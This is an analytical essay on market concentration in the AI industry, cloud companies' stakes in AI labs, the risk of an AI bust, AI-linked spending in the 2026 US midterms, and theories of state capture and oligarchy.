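*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of growing competition. It reports that the HHI for language models sold to developers and businesses fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, which lowered the index by 3,069 points (65² − 34²), while the growth of its rivals raised it by about 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek grew from nothing to 13% of the market within 18 months. Du classes the market as moderately concentrated, using the old threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but it is still highly concentrated under the current threshold.

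Du's shares can hardly be shares of revenue, because DeepSeek charges very little. Measured concentration depends heavily on whether shares are based on usage or revenue. Much of the usage data comes from OpenRouter, where software developers buy access to many companies' models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) found that concentration among model developers on OpenRouter rose by 72%, measured in dollars. It also cites an estimate by Demirer and colleagues that open-weight models handled about 48% of the tokens there in 2025. If those models cost a tenth as much per token as closed ones, they would bring in only 8.5% of the revenue.

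Measuring the market in tokens shows how easily customers can find an alternative, and measuring it in dollars shows which companies can afford to train the next model. OpenRouter's customers are unusual, though, because they have chosen a service that makes switching easy, so its data leaves out customers such as a bank that uses a single supplier.

*Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. OpenAI hasn't had to publish a comparable filing because it has postponed its own listing until 2027, and Google's model business is part of a much larger company. Anthropic's growth is evidence both for and against the view that the industry is becoming more concentrated. It went from well behind OpenAI to a serious rival in a couple of years, but it's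 hard to see how a smaller lab could now raise enough to catch up with either company.

Anthropic is still far from earning monopoly profits. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion, or about 8%. In the first half of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue, so much of what customers pay for its Claude models goes to cloud and chip companies.

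Anthropic also has reason to worry about losing customers. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), and many large clients have no long-term contract. So far they have mostly stayed and bought more.

Prices have fallen quickly for all but the most expensive models. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for a far better model. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, but finds no clear trend for flagship models.

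The flagship result is weaker than it looks. Du sorts models into tiers partly by price and defines a flagship as one that costs more than $5 per million tokens, so a model whose price falls far enough is no longer counted as a flagship. A single case is more persuasive. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $15 per million tokens for o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. Within months DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55. OpenAI's early lead let it charge a high price only briefly.

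In mid-2026 the leading American labs joined the price war and began offering discounts of up to 75%, according to Persuasion's *An AI Crash Is a Real Possibility*.

### New names at the top

The lead in AI can pass from one company to another while the group of leading companies stays much the same. The AI Now Institute (2025), a research organisation critical of the large technology firms, listed the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Persuasion's July 2026 list of the leading developers has the same six companies. In 2023, AI Now had named Stability AI and Inflection AI as challengers, but neither is on the later lists.

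Both lists leave out China, the source of the most important new competition. DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhipu and Moonshot release open-weight models, which limits what the leading labs can charge for work that a slightly older model can do. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average.

A three-month lag matters little for most business uses, such as summarising contracts. But the best open-weight model is a poor substitute for customers such as a company defending its network against an attacker who has the newer model.

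Access to the strongest models has also become less equal, because developers now restrict some of them to selected customers. The developers cite safety, and may well be sincere, but the restrictions affect competition in the same way whatever the motive. Token prices and usage shares don't reflect these restrictions, since they only cover models that are generally available. The market could therefore look increasingly competitive on these measures while a small group of approved customers used much better models.

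### Applications and the acquisitions of 2026

A single HHI for applications would mean little, because a coding assistant doesn't compete with a tool for reading X-rays. Firms can enter cheaply by renting someone else's model, but they then depend on a supplier that can launch a competing product. Persuasion notes that developers quickly copy any use that looks profitable. There are many application firms, but few have much protection from this competition.

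Some of the biggest acquisitions of 2026 combined AI applications or distribution with the layers beneath them, such as chips. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a main channel through which developers get models. Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will continue to support a range of chip and cloud providers.

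Nvidia has good reason to keep plenty of models on the site, since every firm that runs one needs chips. The more plausible danger is that Nvidia would steer developers towards software that runs best on its own chips. A developer who downloaded a model would hardly notice, but makers of rival chips would find it harder to win customers. If so, the purchase would strengthen Nvidia's hold on the chip market more than it would reduce competition between models.

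SpaceX, which already owned xAI, bought the coding assistant Cursor. Cursor's customers could choose between models from several developers, including xAI's rivals. SpaceX now has a reason to favour its own models in Cursor, and those rivals have a reason to stop supplying a competitor's application. Either step would leave programmers with less choice inside Cursor, although they could still move to another assistant.

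### Cloud companies that own parts of labs

Counting companies overstates competition if the companies own stakes in each other. In a typical cloud-for-equity deal, a cloud company invests in a lab and receives shares or a right to shares. The lab agrees to spend much of the money on the investor's servers. The cloud company books that spending as revenue, and if the lab's valuation rises, it can also book a gain on its stake.

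A cloud company that invests in an AI lab can have an advantage over other investors if the lab spends the money on the company's servers. Suppose the company pays $10 billion for shares, the lab spends $8 billion of that on the servers, and running them costs $4 billion. The company makes $4 billion on the servers, which reduces the net cost of its shares to $6 billion, so it can outbid a pension fund that has to pay the full price. The discount disappears if other customers would have paid $8 billion for the same servers. They might in a chip shortage, so the advantage is largest when the cloud company has spare capacity.

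In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on three partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained varying rights to revenue, consultation and exclusivity alongside their financial stakes. They warned that such deals could limit other firms' access to compute and engineers, raise labs' costs of switching cloud providers, and give the investors sensitive information about the labs. The report did not find that anyone had broken the law. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, treats the report as a guide to bringing antitrust cases, arguing that the deals bind promising labs to the firms they might otherwise displace.

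Large technology companies' stakes in AI developers have since become very large. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake Sharma values at $135 billion, and has the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings, and Alphabet, Google's parent, booked unrealised gains of about $28.7 billion. Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that Microsoft invested partly to protect its cloud business. Microsoft's chief technology officer had described OpenAI leaving for Amazon as his worst case.

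A minority stake in a rival reduces a company's incentive to compete with it, by an amount that can be roughly calculated. If Microsoft wins a customer from OpenAI, and OpenAI loses $100 of profit as a result, Microsoft loses $27 through its 27% stake. Microsoft still gains if the customer is worth more than $27 to it. This simple calculation leaves out the influence and information that a large shareholder can have.

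AI labs have become less dependent on any one partner. Anthropic has compute contracts worth roughly $637 billion with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX's AI business and three smaller suppliers, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft also resell Claude while offering their own models. With so many suppliers, none can easily cut Anthropic off, but the largest are all its competitors.

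Sharma goes further and calls the result only an appearance of competition. The price cuts of 2026 are hard to reconcile with that, since firms only pretending to compete would have no reason to give up so much revenue. The cross-holdings seem more likely to matter later, if the price war ends and the remaining firms have to decide how hard to compete for profits.

### Large and small firms that use AI

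AI could also raise concentration in the rest of the economy if large firms gain more from using it than small ones. The best-known evidence is *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, 2024), which used résumés and job advertisements to estimate how many AI-skilled workers each listed American company employed between 2010 and 2018. When a company's AI workforce grew by one standard deviation more than average, its sales grew by about 20% more over the period. Employment rose by a similar amount, so these firms didn't grow by replacing staff.

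The gains went mainly to firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Successful firms might have hired more AI specialists simply because they could afford them, so the researchers also compared firms by their links to universities that had been strong in AI research before the boom. Those links should affect how easily a firm could hire specialists without directly affecting its sales. The result was the same.

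In 2015, before large language models, a company that wanted AI needed its own data and specialists, which favoured the largest companies. In 2026 a dentist can pay for the same chatbot as a bank. That should help small firms catch up, unless the main advantage comes from reorganising a business around AI, which may still take specialists and money.

More than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). So did just over 30% of the Global 2000, a wider list of the world's largest listed companies. Anthropic had nearly 12,000 customers at this level, so roughly 95% of them were outside the Global 2000.

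The biggest companies have clearly adopted AI heavily, but spending has also spread well beyond them. A $100,000 threshold excludes almost every small business, and spending isn't the same as growth. Testing whether the gap between firms is widening would require following the sales of large and small users over several years, as Babina and colleagues did.

Economists also disagree about whether American industries were becoming more concentrated before AI. Akimitsu cites studies finding that most did after the late 1990s, and a 2026 study finding that the median HHI, a measure of market concentration, fell in narrowly defined product markets between 1994 and 2019. If the gap between large and small firms widens in the next few years, it could therefore partly continue an older, disputed trend.

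### Would a bust make the biggest firms bigger?

Investors became much less confident in the autumn of 2026. By late November, chip stocks were about 40% below their June peak, according to the investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily's *Off the Rails* (2026), and Anthropic's newly listed shares had fallen below their initial price. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those of the American railroads, unless regulators act first.

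The comparison with railroads is reasonable in scale. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will average 3.63% of national output between 2025 and 2032, compared with 2.24% for railroads between 1870 and 1890. Fortune (2026) counts three railroad booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. After the last bust, J. P. Morgan and other financiers combined many of the bankrupt lines into a few large systems, roughly as one would expect from Wheeler's argument.

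A bust raises the HHI almost automatically. Five firms with shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% have an HHI of 2,250. If the smallest closes and its customers spread across the others in proportion to their size, the HHI rises to about 2,650. If the largest firm buys it instead, the HHI rises to 2,850. The increase lasts unless new firms enter afterwards. Wheeler's argument therefore depends on which firms run out of money first and how hard entry would be after a crash.

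Specialist firms are likely to run out of money first. *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, was paying 16% interest on long-term debt in late 2026. Anthropic's $637 billion of compute contracts equal almost 14 years of revenue at its second-quarter 2026 rate. This may not be a problem, because the company is growing fast. But Not Boring's *Of Miracles and Moats* considers it possible that, if growth slowed, the commitments would force Anthropic to sell itself to a company such as Amazon or Apple. Amazon would be a natural buyer because it is already a shareholder and supplier.

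The largest technology companies are stronger but no longer have unlimited cash. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports an analyst's projection that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in that time. Meta has been seeking up to $95 billion from new shares. A crash would also hurt these companies through the labs they partly own, because they would lose a major customer as their shares in it lost value. Nvidia would still have $390 billion of supply commitments, although that is about a year and a half of net income at its recent rate of profit.

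A crash could make it easier for new companies to enter the AI industry, because failed companies would sell their chips and data centres cheaply. Cheap leftover infrastructure has helped newcomers after earlier booms. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* argues that the benefits are unlikely to spread as widely this time, but suggests that open-weight models could serve a similar purpose. People could keep using the models they had already downloaded even if the developers failed. But training new models would still require funding, and the companies that release models for free might be among the first to stop releasing them.

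Politics could also work against the largest AI companies. Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (Hendrix, 2026) that a crash would be an opportunity to reform the sector if lawmakers prepare for it. But a panicked government may equally approve a merger with little scrutiny to save jobs, and American merger law already makes some allowance for buying a failing firm.

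Wheeler's argument looks strongest for a moderate bust, in which the specialist labs and data-centre companies run short of money but the giants don't. In a severe bust, the giants might be too busy with their own losses to buy anything.

### A verdict for each layer

The chip market is the closest thing to a monopoly in the AI industry. Google's TPUs are a serious alternative, but Nvidia's margins and its hold on scarce memory suggest that its market power has not weakened so far. Nvidia's suppliers are even more concentrated, and building a new competitor to them would take many years.

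Ownership of cloud computing and data centres is becoming more concentrated in the five largest companies. These companies still compete strongly with one another, and this part of the industry is nowhere near a monopoly.

The market for AI models has become more competitive since 2023 for anyone who can use a cheap or slightly older model. At the frontier, revenue is probably concentrating again. The cost of staying there makes the number of leading labs more likely to fall than rise, and a bust would speed up the decline.

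New firms can still enter the market for AI applications, but their suppliers are entering it too and buying some of the best-placed firms. Among firms that only use AI, evidence from before 2019 suggests that the largest gained most. It's too early to say whether cheap chatbots have changed that.

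## How does market power turn into political power?

A firm with market power can spend part of its profits on lobbying and elections, then use the influence it gains to protect those profits. The economist Luigi Zingales described this circle in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) and named it after the Medici, the bankers who came to rule Renaissance Florence. He argued that market power makes a firm both more able to seek political power and more in need of it. Its profits pay for the lobbying, and it stands to lose them if a change in the law lets competitors in. A firm with close competitors, such as a bakery on a street with five others, has little profit to spend on politics or to protect.

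Zingales thought the circle would close in some places but not others, depending on where politicians get their power, how the media market works, whether prosecutors and judges are independent, what campaign finance law allows and which ideology dominates. A rich firm has less influence over a politician who needs votes more than donations, especially if journalists can afford to investigate the donations. He wanted a "Goldilocks" balance, in which neither governments nor firms have too much power over the other.

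### A politician who sells protection

Callander, Foarta and Sugaya (2022), in *Market Competition and Political Influence*, modelled the circle mathematically and found that it has a limit. The model has two firms, one with better technology than the other, and a politician who wants payments from them. Better technology lowers production costs, and each firm can pay to improve its technology one step at a time. In any period the politician can set a minimum technology standard that only the firm with better technology can meet. This shuts out the other firm, and that firm's rival shares its extra profit with the politician.

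The extra profit from protection shrinks as the leader gets further ahead. Suppose the firms are in Cournot competition, customers buy 100 units minus one for each dollar of the price, and the weaker firm's cost is $60 a unit. If the leader's cost is $50, it earns $400 with competition and $625 as a protected monopolist, so it would pay up to $225 for protection. If the leader's cost is $30, protection is worth about $114. If it is $20, protection is worth nothing, because even a monopolist would charge $60, and the weaker firm can't make a profit at that price.

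A politician who wants to keep collecting payments therefore has a reason to stop the leader from getting too far ahead. Callander and colleagues show that once the lead passes a certain point, the politician withdraws protection and lets the weaker firm back in, hoping it will catch up and make protection valuable again. The leader foresees this and stops improving its technology just short of that point. The market settles into a protected monopoly that no longer innovates, and its technology is usually worse than it would be if the leader's monopoly were guaranteed.

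This happens because the leader can use better technology and political protection as substitutes, but the politician can only sell protection. She wants some competition to survive, but only because the threat of it keeps the leader paying. In a variant of the model, the weaker firm leaves for good after being excluded for long enough, which gradually removes that threat. The leader then invests more but ends up with a permanent monopoly.

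In AI, the standard might be a safety licence that only the best-funded lab could obtain. Judging by the model, such a licence would be worth most to a lab with a small lead, and the current leaders are close together. A lab that pulled far ahead through the intelligence feedback loop would gain little from the licence, so politicians would lose some of their leverage over that lab.

The prediction that the leader stops innovating fits AI much less well. Callander and colleagues assume that demand never grows, and that the leader would rather be a monopolist with today's technology than have technology one step better and face competition. A lab that expects its next model to multiply its revenue wouldn't make that choice. They also leave out voters, who mattered a great deal in 2026.

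### Lobbying after mergers

In theory, a merger could lead to more lobbying or less. If a new rule would be worth $10 million to each of two firms, and lobbying for it costs $15 million, neither firm will pay for it alone. If they merge, the rule is worth $20 million to the combined firm, which will pay. But if the two firms had been lobbying against each other, perhaps over which of them should get a licence, the merger would end that spending.

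In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti combined data on American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying spending and campaign contributions. They found that mergers were associated with more lobbying, and found some evidence that they were also associated with higher campaign contributions.

The merger may not have caused the extra lobbying. A firm that expects new regulation could buy a rival and hire lobbyists in the same year for the same reason, and some of the extra lobbying may be aimed at getting the merger approved. Firms may also spend more on lobbying without achieving anything. The leading AI labs became large mainly through their own growth rather than mergers, so the finding applies more directly to deals such as Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face. Still, the finding supports the first half of Zingales's circle, in which firms with more market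 power put more into politics.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI investors and executives put much of their money for the 2026 congressional elections into super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks the network's finances. Public First, an opposing network, launched a few months later to support candidates who favour stricter regulation.

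| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest disclosed donors | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna ($25 million together) | Public First Action, a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Independent expenditures in federal races | $37.3 million | At least $26.4 million |
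| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The total spending and the election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The figures for independent expenditures, which pay for messages for or against a particular candidate, come from election filings. Public First's figure is the sum of $18.5 million for its Democratic committee, from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), and $7.9 million for its Republican one, from Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). The rest of each network's spending probably includes state races and general advertising about AI.

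The filings also leave much undisclosed. The super PAC Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Sledge's analysis of the filings for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

On the other side, Anthropic (2026) says it has given Public First Action $40 million on condition that none of it influences an election. That condition may matter less than it seems, because the non-profit can use Anthropic's money for public education and spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own to a Public First super PAC. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* points out that OpenAI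 likewise says it is staying out of the midterms, and that the Brockmans give as individuals.

Little of this money can have come from monopoly profits, because Anthropic has barely begun to make a profit and Leading the Future's largest donors are mostly spending fortunes they made by investing in technology companies. The political spending in Zingales's circle seems to have started before companies had fully established their market power. Investors who expect large profits already have a reason to protect them, so breaking up monopolies wouldn't necessarily stop this kind of spending.

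The sums are also small by the industry's standards. The two networks spent as much on the midterms as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend on capital investment in about 75 minutes. Elon Musk, who owns an AI developer, alone put more than $445 million into the election, according to NDTV Profit. Including him would make the total almost five times as large, though his political interests go well beyond AI.

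### The New York 12th district primary

The two networks fought hardest over the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator and the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, New York's AI transparency law. Sledge found that the networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries.

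Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted, but little of this was due to Leading the Future. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent just over $8 million against him, while super PACs that favour AI regulation spent more than $19 million on his side. Lasher had the support of the district's long-serving congressman and the governor, along with at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

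The attacks may have helped Bores by making him famous. His odds on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's odds also rose, from 61% to 68%, so both gained at the expense of other candidates. Lasher won and said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of "the two big AI companies".

Leading the Future may have cared more about frightening other candidates than about this seat. Transformer compares its campaign with the one against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost in 2024 after the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent over $40 million to oppose him. A few defeats like his could keep many politicians quiet. But Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Brown won a seat in 2026, partly by campaigning against data centres.

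Leading the Future also lost support over the Bores campaign. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, said he wouldn't give again. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

### How much influence the money bought

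The 41 winning candidates that Leading the Future backed are weak evidence of its influence, because many ran in safe seats and would have won anyway. The network also spent between $4.1 million and $5.2 million, depending on the count, supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points. Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

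Winning candidates don't always do what the groups that backed them want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI regulation. Meanwhile, candidates who had written major AI laws in Colorado and California won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

Voters had become hostile to the industry by then. Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear these voters more than they feared pro-AI spending. Politicians' need for votes did a lot to stop the circle Zingales describes, while American campaign finance law did little.

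Money probably has more effect on questions that voters don't follow, such as how a law defines a safety test. It also has more effect in blocking a bill than in passing one. A bill has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a lobby can block it by persuading a minority of senators. But Leading the Future needs a new federal law to override the states, and its opponents can block that in the same way. State laws remain in force as long as neither side can get a bill through Congress.

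Both networks promote AI, and neither is campaigning to break up the largest developers, so their rivalry does little to protect the public on that question. Companies can also gain influence through government contracts, which don't depend on winning elections.

### The railroad comparison

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, compares the AI boom with the growth of the American railroads after the Civil War. Both needed enormous capital, which favoured a few very rich owners. Industrialists of that period formed trusts, alliances that let them charge monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to ignore this. The journalist Derek Thompson credits the railroads with creating the modern lobbying industry.

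Railroad owners could also make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to put the tracks. Zuckerman fears that AI companies will have a similar but less visible power over information, because they could steer a chatbot's answers towards their business and political partners. Someone asking a chatbot for advice may never know what it left out, whereas a town could see that the railroad had bypassed it.

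The comparison with railroads fails in several ways. A farmer served by one railroad had no other practical way to get grain to a distant city, but most AI customers can change supplier in an afternoon. The railroads depended heavily on public land from the start, whereas AI developers have grown mainly on private capital. But AI developers need local permission to build data centres, which gives cities some power over them.

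Zuckerman notes that reform took decades and relied on the secret ballot, ballot initiatives and investigative journalism. Americans already have all of these, so a political response may come faster this time.

Princeton CITP argues that today's owners of AI infrastructure may be able to collect much more of the gains from what they build than earlier infrastructure owners could. That would leave a cloud company with more money to spend on politics than a railroad that earned only freight charges.

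The railroads also show why a regulated industry might welcome its regulator. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to control the railroads. Five years later the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised the president of one railroad company not to seek the commission's abolition. He explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was almost entirely nominal.

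### AI laws that the largest firms endorsed

Olney's letter raises the suspicion that AI laws supported by AI companies may serve those companies' interests. Citation Needed's *Networks* notes that critics accuse Anthropic of promoting policies that would benefit its business. The main test case is California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed before it became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

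SB 53 doesn't look like the protective standard in Callander and colleagues' model. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it burdens market leaders more than newcomers. A law that required every developer to pass the same expensive tests would look much more like that standard.

The industry's influence is easier to see in what SB 53 leaves out. A year earlier, California's governor had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. SB 53 dropped both provisions and limits fines to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every 15 minutes in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had been publishing its safety policy for two years, so it gave up little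 by supporting a law that required one.

Before signing New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, the governor negotiated the maximum fine for a first violation down from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law, while OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against the law's sponsor.

These laws restrain the companies, but only lightly, partly because of the companies' own influence. This is well short of state capture, in which firms shape the rules to their own advantage, because both laws create duties that the companies didn't have before. Some of the industry evidently finds state regulation burdensome enough to spend tens of millions of dollars trying to override it. A better test of whether governments can restrain the largest developers would be a law that those developers opposed and that a government then enforced against them.

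## When do corporate and government power count as merged, and who benefits?

Corporate and government power have merged when a firm and a government use force jointly or for each other, and neither acts as an independent check on the other. Government contracts, subsidies and successful lobbying don't by themselves amount to a merger, because the government can still fine the company and the company can still take the government to court. A merger may enrich a small group of owners, or it may mainly serve a ruler or even the public. Most theories that help distinguish these cases come from studies of warlords, dictators and post-Soviet tycoons, so they need some adapting to AI companies.

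### Ordinary dealings between firms and governments

Governments and companies constantly deal with each other without merging their power. In ordinary contracting, a police force buys patrol cars from the carmaker with the best offer, and the carmaker has no say in whom the officers arrest. In regulation, the government restrains the company. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, allows fines of up to 6% of a large online platform's annual turnover (Singh and Reuel, 2025, *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*).

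Companies lobby to put pressure on the government, as when OpenAI and Google asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on the data they use to train models. Industrial policy is public support for an industry the government wants to grow, such as the funding that the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided for American chip factories. Such dealings can be unwise or corrupt, but they don't give a company a say over the use of force.

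Singh and Reuel sort such dealings by whether a state or an AI firm acts, and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. They give one main case for each combination:

| | Strengthens the other | Weakens the other |
|---|---|---|
| State acts | US deregulation and support for the Stargate data-centre project | EU rules for platforms and AI |
| Firm acts | DeepSeek's censorship of its models to comply with Chinese law | Meta's recommendation algorithms, which Russian agents exploited during the 2016 US election |

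In Singh and Reuel's scheme, a government can shield a company from competition while the company supplies surveillance, and both gain power over everyone else. This corrects the common assumption that any power one side gains, the other loses. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on international law, comes closer to that assumption when it describes AI as shifting economic and political power away from governments. A merger seems most likely when the two sides support each other. But a drug company that receives research grants and supplies vaccines would fall into the same two categories in the scheme, so mutual support doesn't prove a merger.

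Singh and Reuel also don't ask who benefits. They define power as a state's or firm's ability to influence, constrain or enable the other, which leaves out everyone else. DeepSeek's censorship may strengthen the Chinese state without making the company's owner richer, and it doesn't help Chinese users who want to read about Tiananmen Square.

Sometimes even who pays is unclear. Singh and Reuel describe Stargate's $500 billion in one place as a planned investment by the US Department of Energy, and in another as a public-private partnership that includes OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. Taxpayers would be subsidising the owners in the first case, but the owners would be risking at least some of their own money in the second.

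### The line attributed to Mussolini

People who worry about mergers of this kind often quote Benito Mussolini as saying that fascism should be called corporatism because it is the merger of state and corporate power, but nobody appears to have found the line in anything he wrote or said. It is usually attributed to *The Doctrine of Fascism*, a 1932 encyclopedia essay he published with the philosopher Giovanni Gentile's help, which doesn't contain it.

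The quotation also misuses the word, because Mussolini's "corporations" were official bodies rather than companies. They were loosely modelled on medieval guilds, and representatives of an industry's employers and workers met in them under state supervision. The regime banned strikes and lockouts in 1926 and set up 22 corporations in 1934. Under corporatism the state was supposed to settle conflicts between classes in the national interest, but workers lost their independent unions while employers kept much of their own organisation. Business owners gained from this, but the state and the Fascist Party controlled the use of force.

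### Winters on who defends the wealth

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters defines oligarchy as the politics of wealth defence. He argues that rich people disagree about issues like abortion and immigration but share an interest in protecting their wealth, because great wealth always attracts threats. *Billionaires Oligarchy within*, La Vie des idées' review of his book *Oligarchy* (2011), describes how he classifies oligarchies. He distinguishes them by whether the oligarchs use violence themselves, and by whether they live under collective institutions or under fragmented, personal rule.

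| Type of oligarchy | Who uses force to defend wealth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each oligarch separately | Lords in medieval Europe |
| Ruling | The oligarchs collectively | The Roman Republic |
| Sultanistic | One ruler, who protects the other oligarchs | Indonesia under Suharto |
| Civil | A state with impersonal laws | The United States |

In warring and ruling oligarchies, the people who own the wealth also command the force. The East India Company, which had its own army, also combined wealth and force in one organisation. In a sultanistic oligarchy, owners depend on a ruler's personal favour. Wealth and force are properly separate only in a civil oligarchy. According to Winters's *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), this separation came about when oligarchs gave up their weapons and accepted the same laws as other citizens, and in return the state protected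 their property. He adds that when a state stops protecting property, rich people arm themselves or hire militias again.

Great inequality is poor evidence that a firm and a government have merged, because the rich can benefit greatly from this bargain without any merger. By Winters's figures, the 400 Americans with the highest incomes paid an effective tax rate of 16.5% in 2007, about half the top published rate, by using lawyers, accountants and lobbyists. In a 2026 Democracy Now! interview, he still described the United States as both a democracy and an oligarchy, and he thought AI controlled by very few people could make it far more unequal.

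*Winters on Oligarchy* (2011) describes two cases in which the rich stopped cooperating with the state. Suharto protected Indonesia's rich for years, but they deserted him when his grown children's looting threatened them, and he fell from power. In the United States, many of the rich stopped filing tax returns after Congress raised the top income tax rate to 77% in 1918. In 1921, people with incomes above $1 million filed at a tenth of the 1916 rate, and Congress cut their taxes three times by 1926. Winters calls this a tax strike, though a recession and legal tax shelters probably explain some of the fall in filings.

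A review in La Vie des idées objects that Winters assumes, but never proves, that wealth defence drives powerful people. A warlord may seize land because he wants to be rich, or because he needs money to pay soldiers and stay alive. The review also questions whether any society with rich people would fall outside Winters's definition of oligarchy. Both objections seem right to me. His types of oligarchy help identify who commands the force, but they can't show whose interests it serves.

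### State capture and the survey of firms

The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) began measuring state capture in the late 1990s, when a few businessmen seemed to be running parts of the former Soviet bloc. Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, in *Seize the state, seize the day* (2000), defined state capture as firms shaping the rules through private payments to officials and politicians. They distinguished it from influence, in which a firm shapes the rules without paying, and from administrative corruption, in which a firm pays to change how officials apply existing rules.

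The three also differ in who benefits. Officials keep most of the gains from administrative corruption and share the gains from state capture with the firm, while the gains from influence go mainly to the firm.

In 1999, interviewers questioned managers or owners of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 post-communist countries. They visited 125 to 150 firms in most countries and 552 in Russia. *Capture al Estado, capture al día*, the Spanish edition of the study (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2001), uses two measures of state capture. One is the share of firms directly affected by practices such as the sale of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court decisions. The other is whether a firm had itself paid to shape the rules. Counting only the firms that paid would be misleading, because one powerful monopoly could capture more of a state than many weak firms competing to bribe officials.

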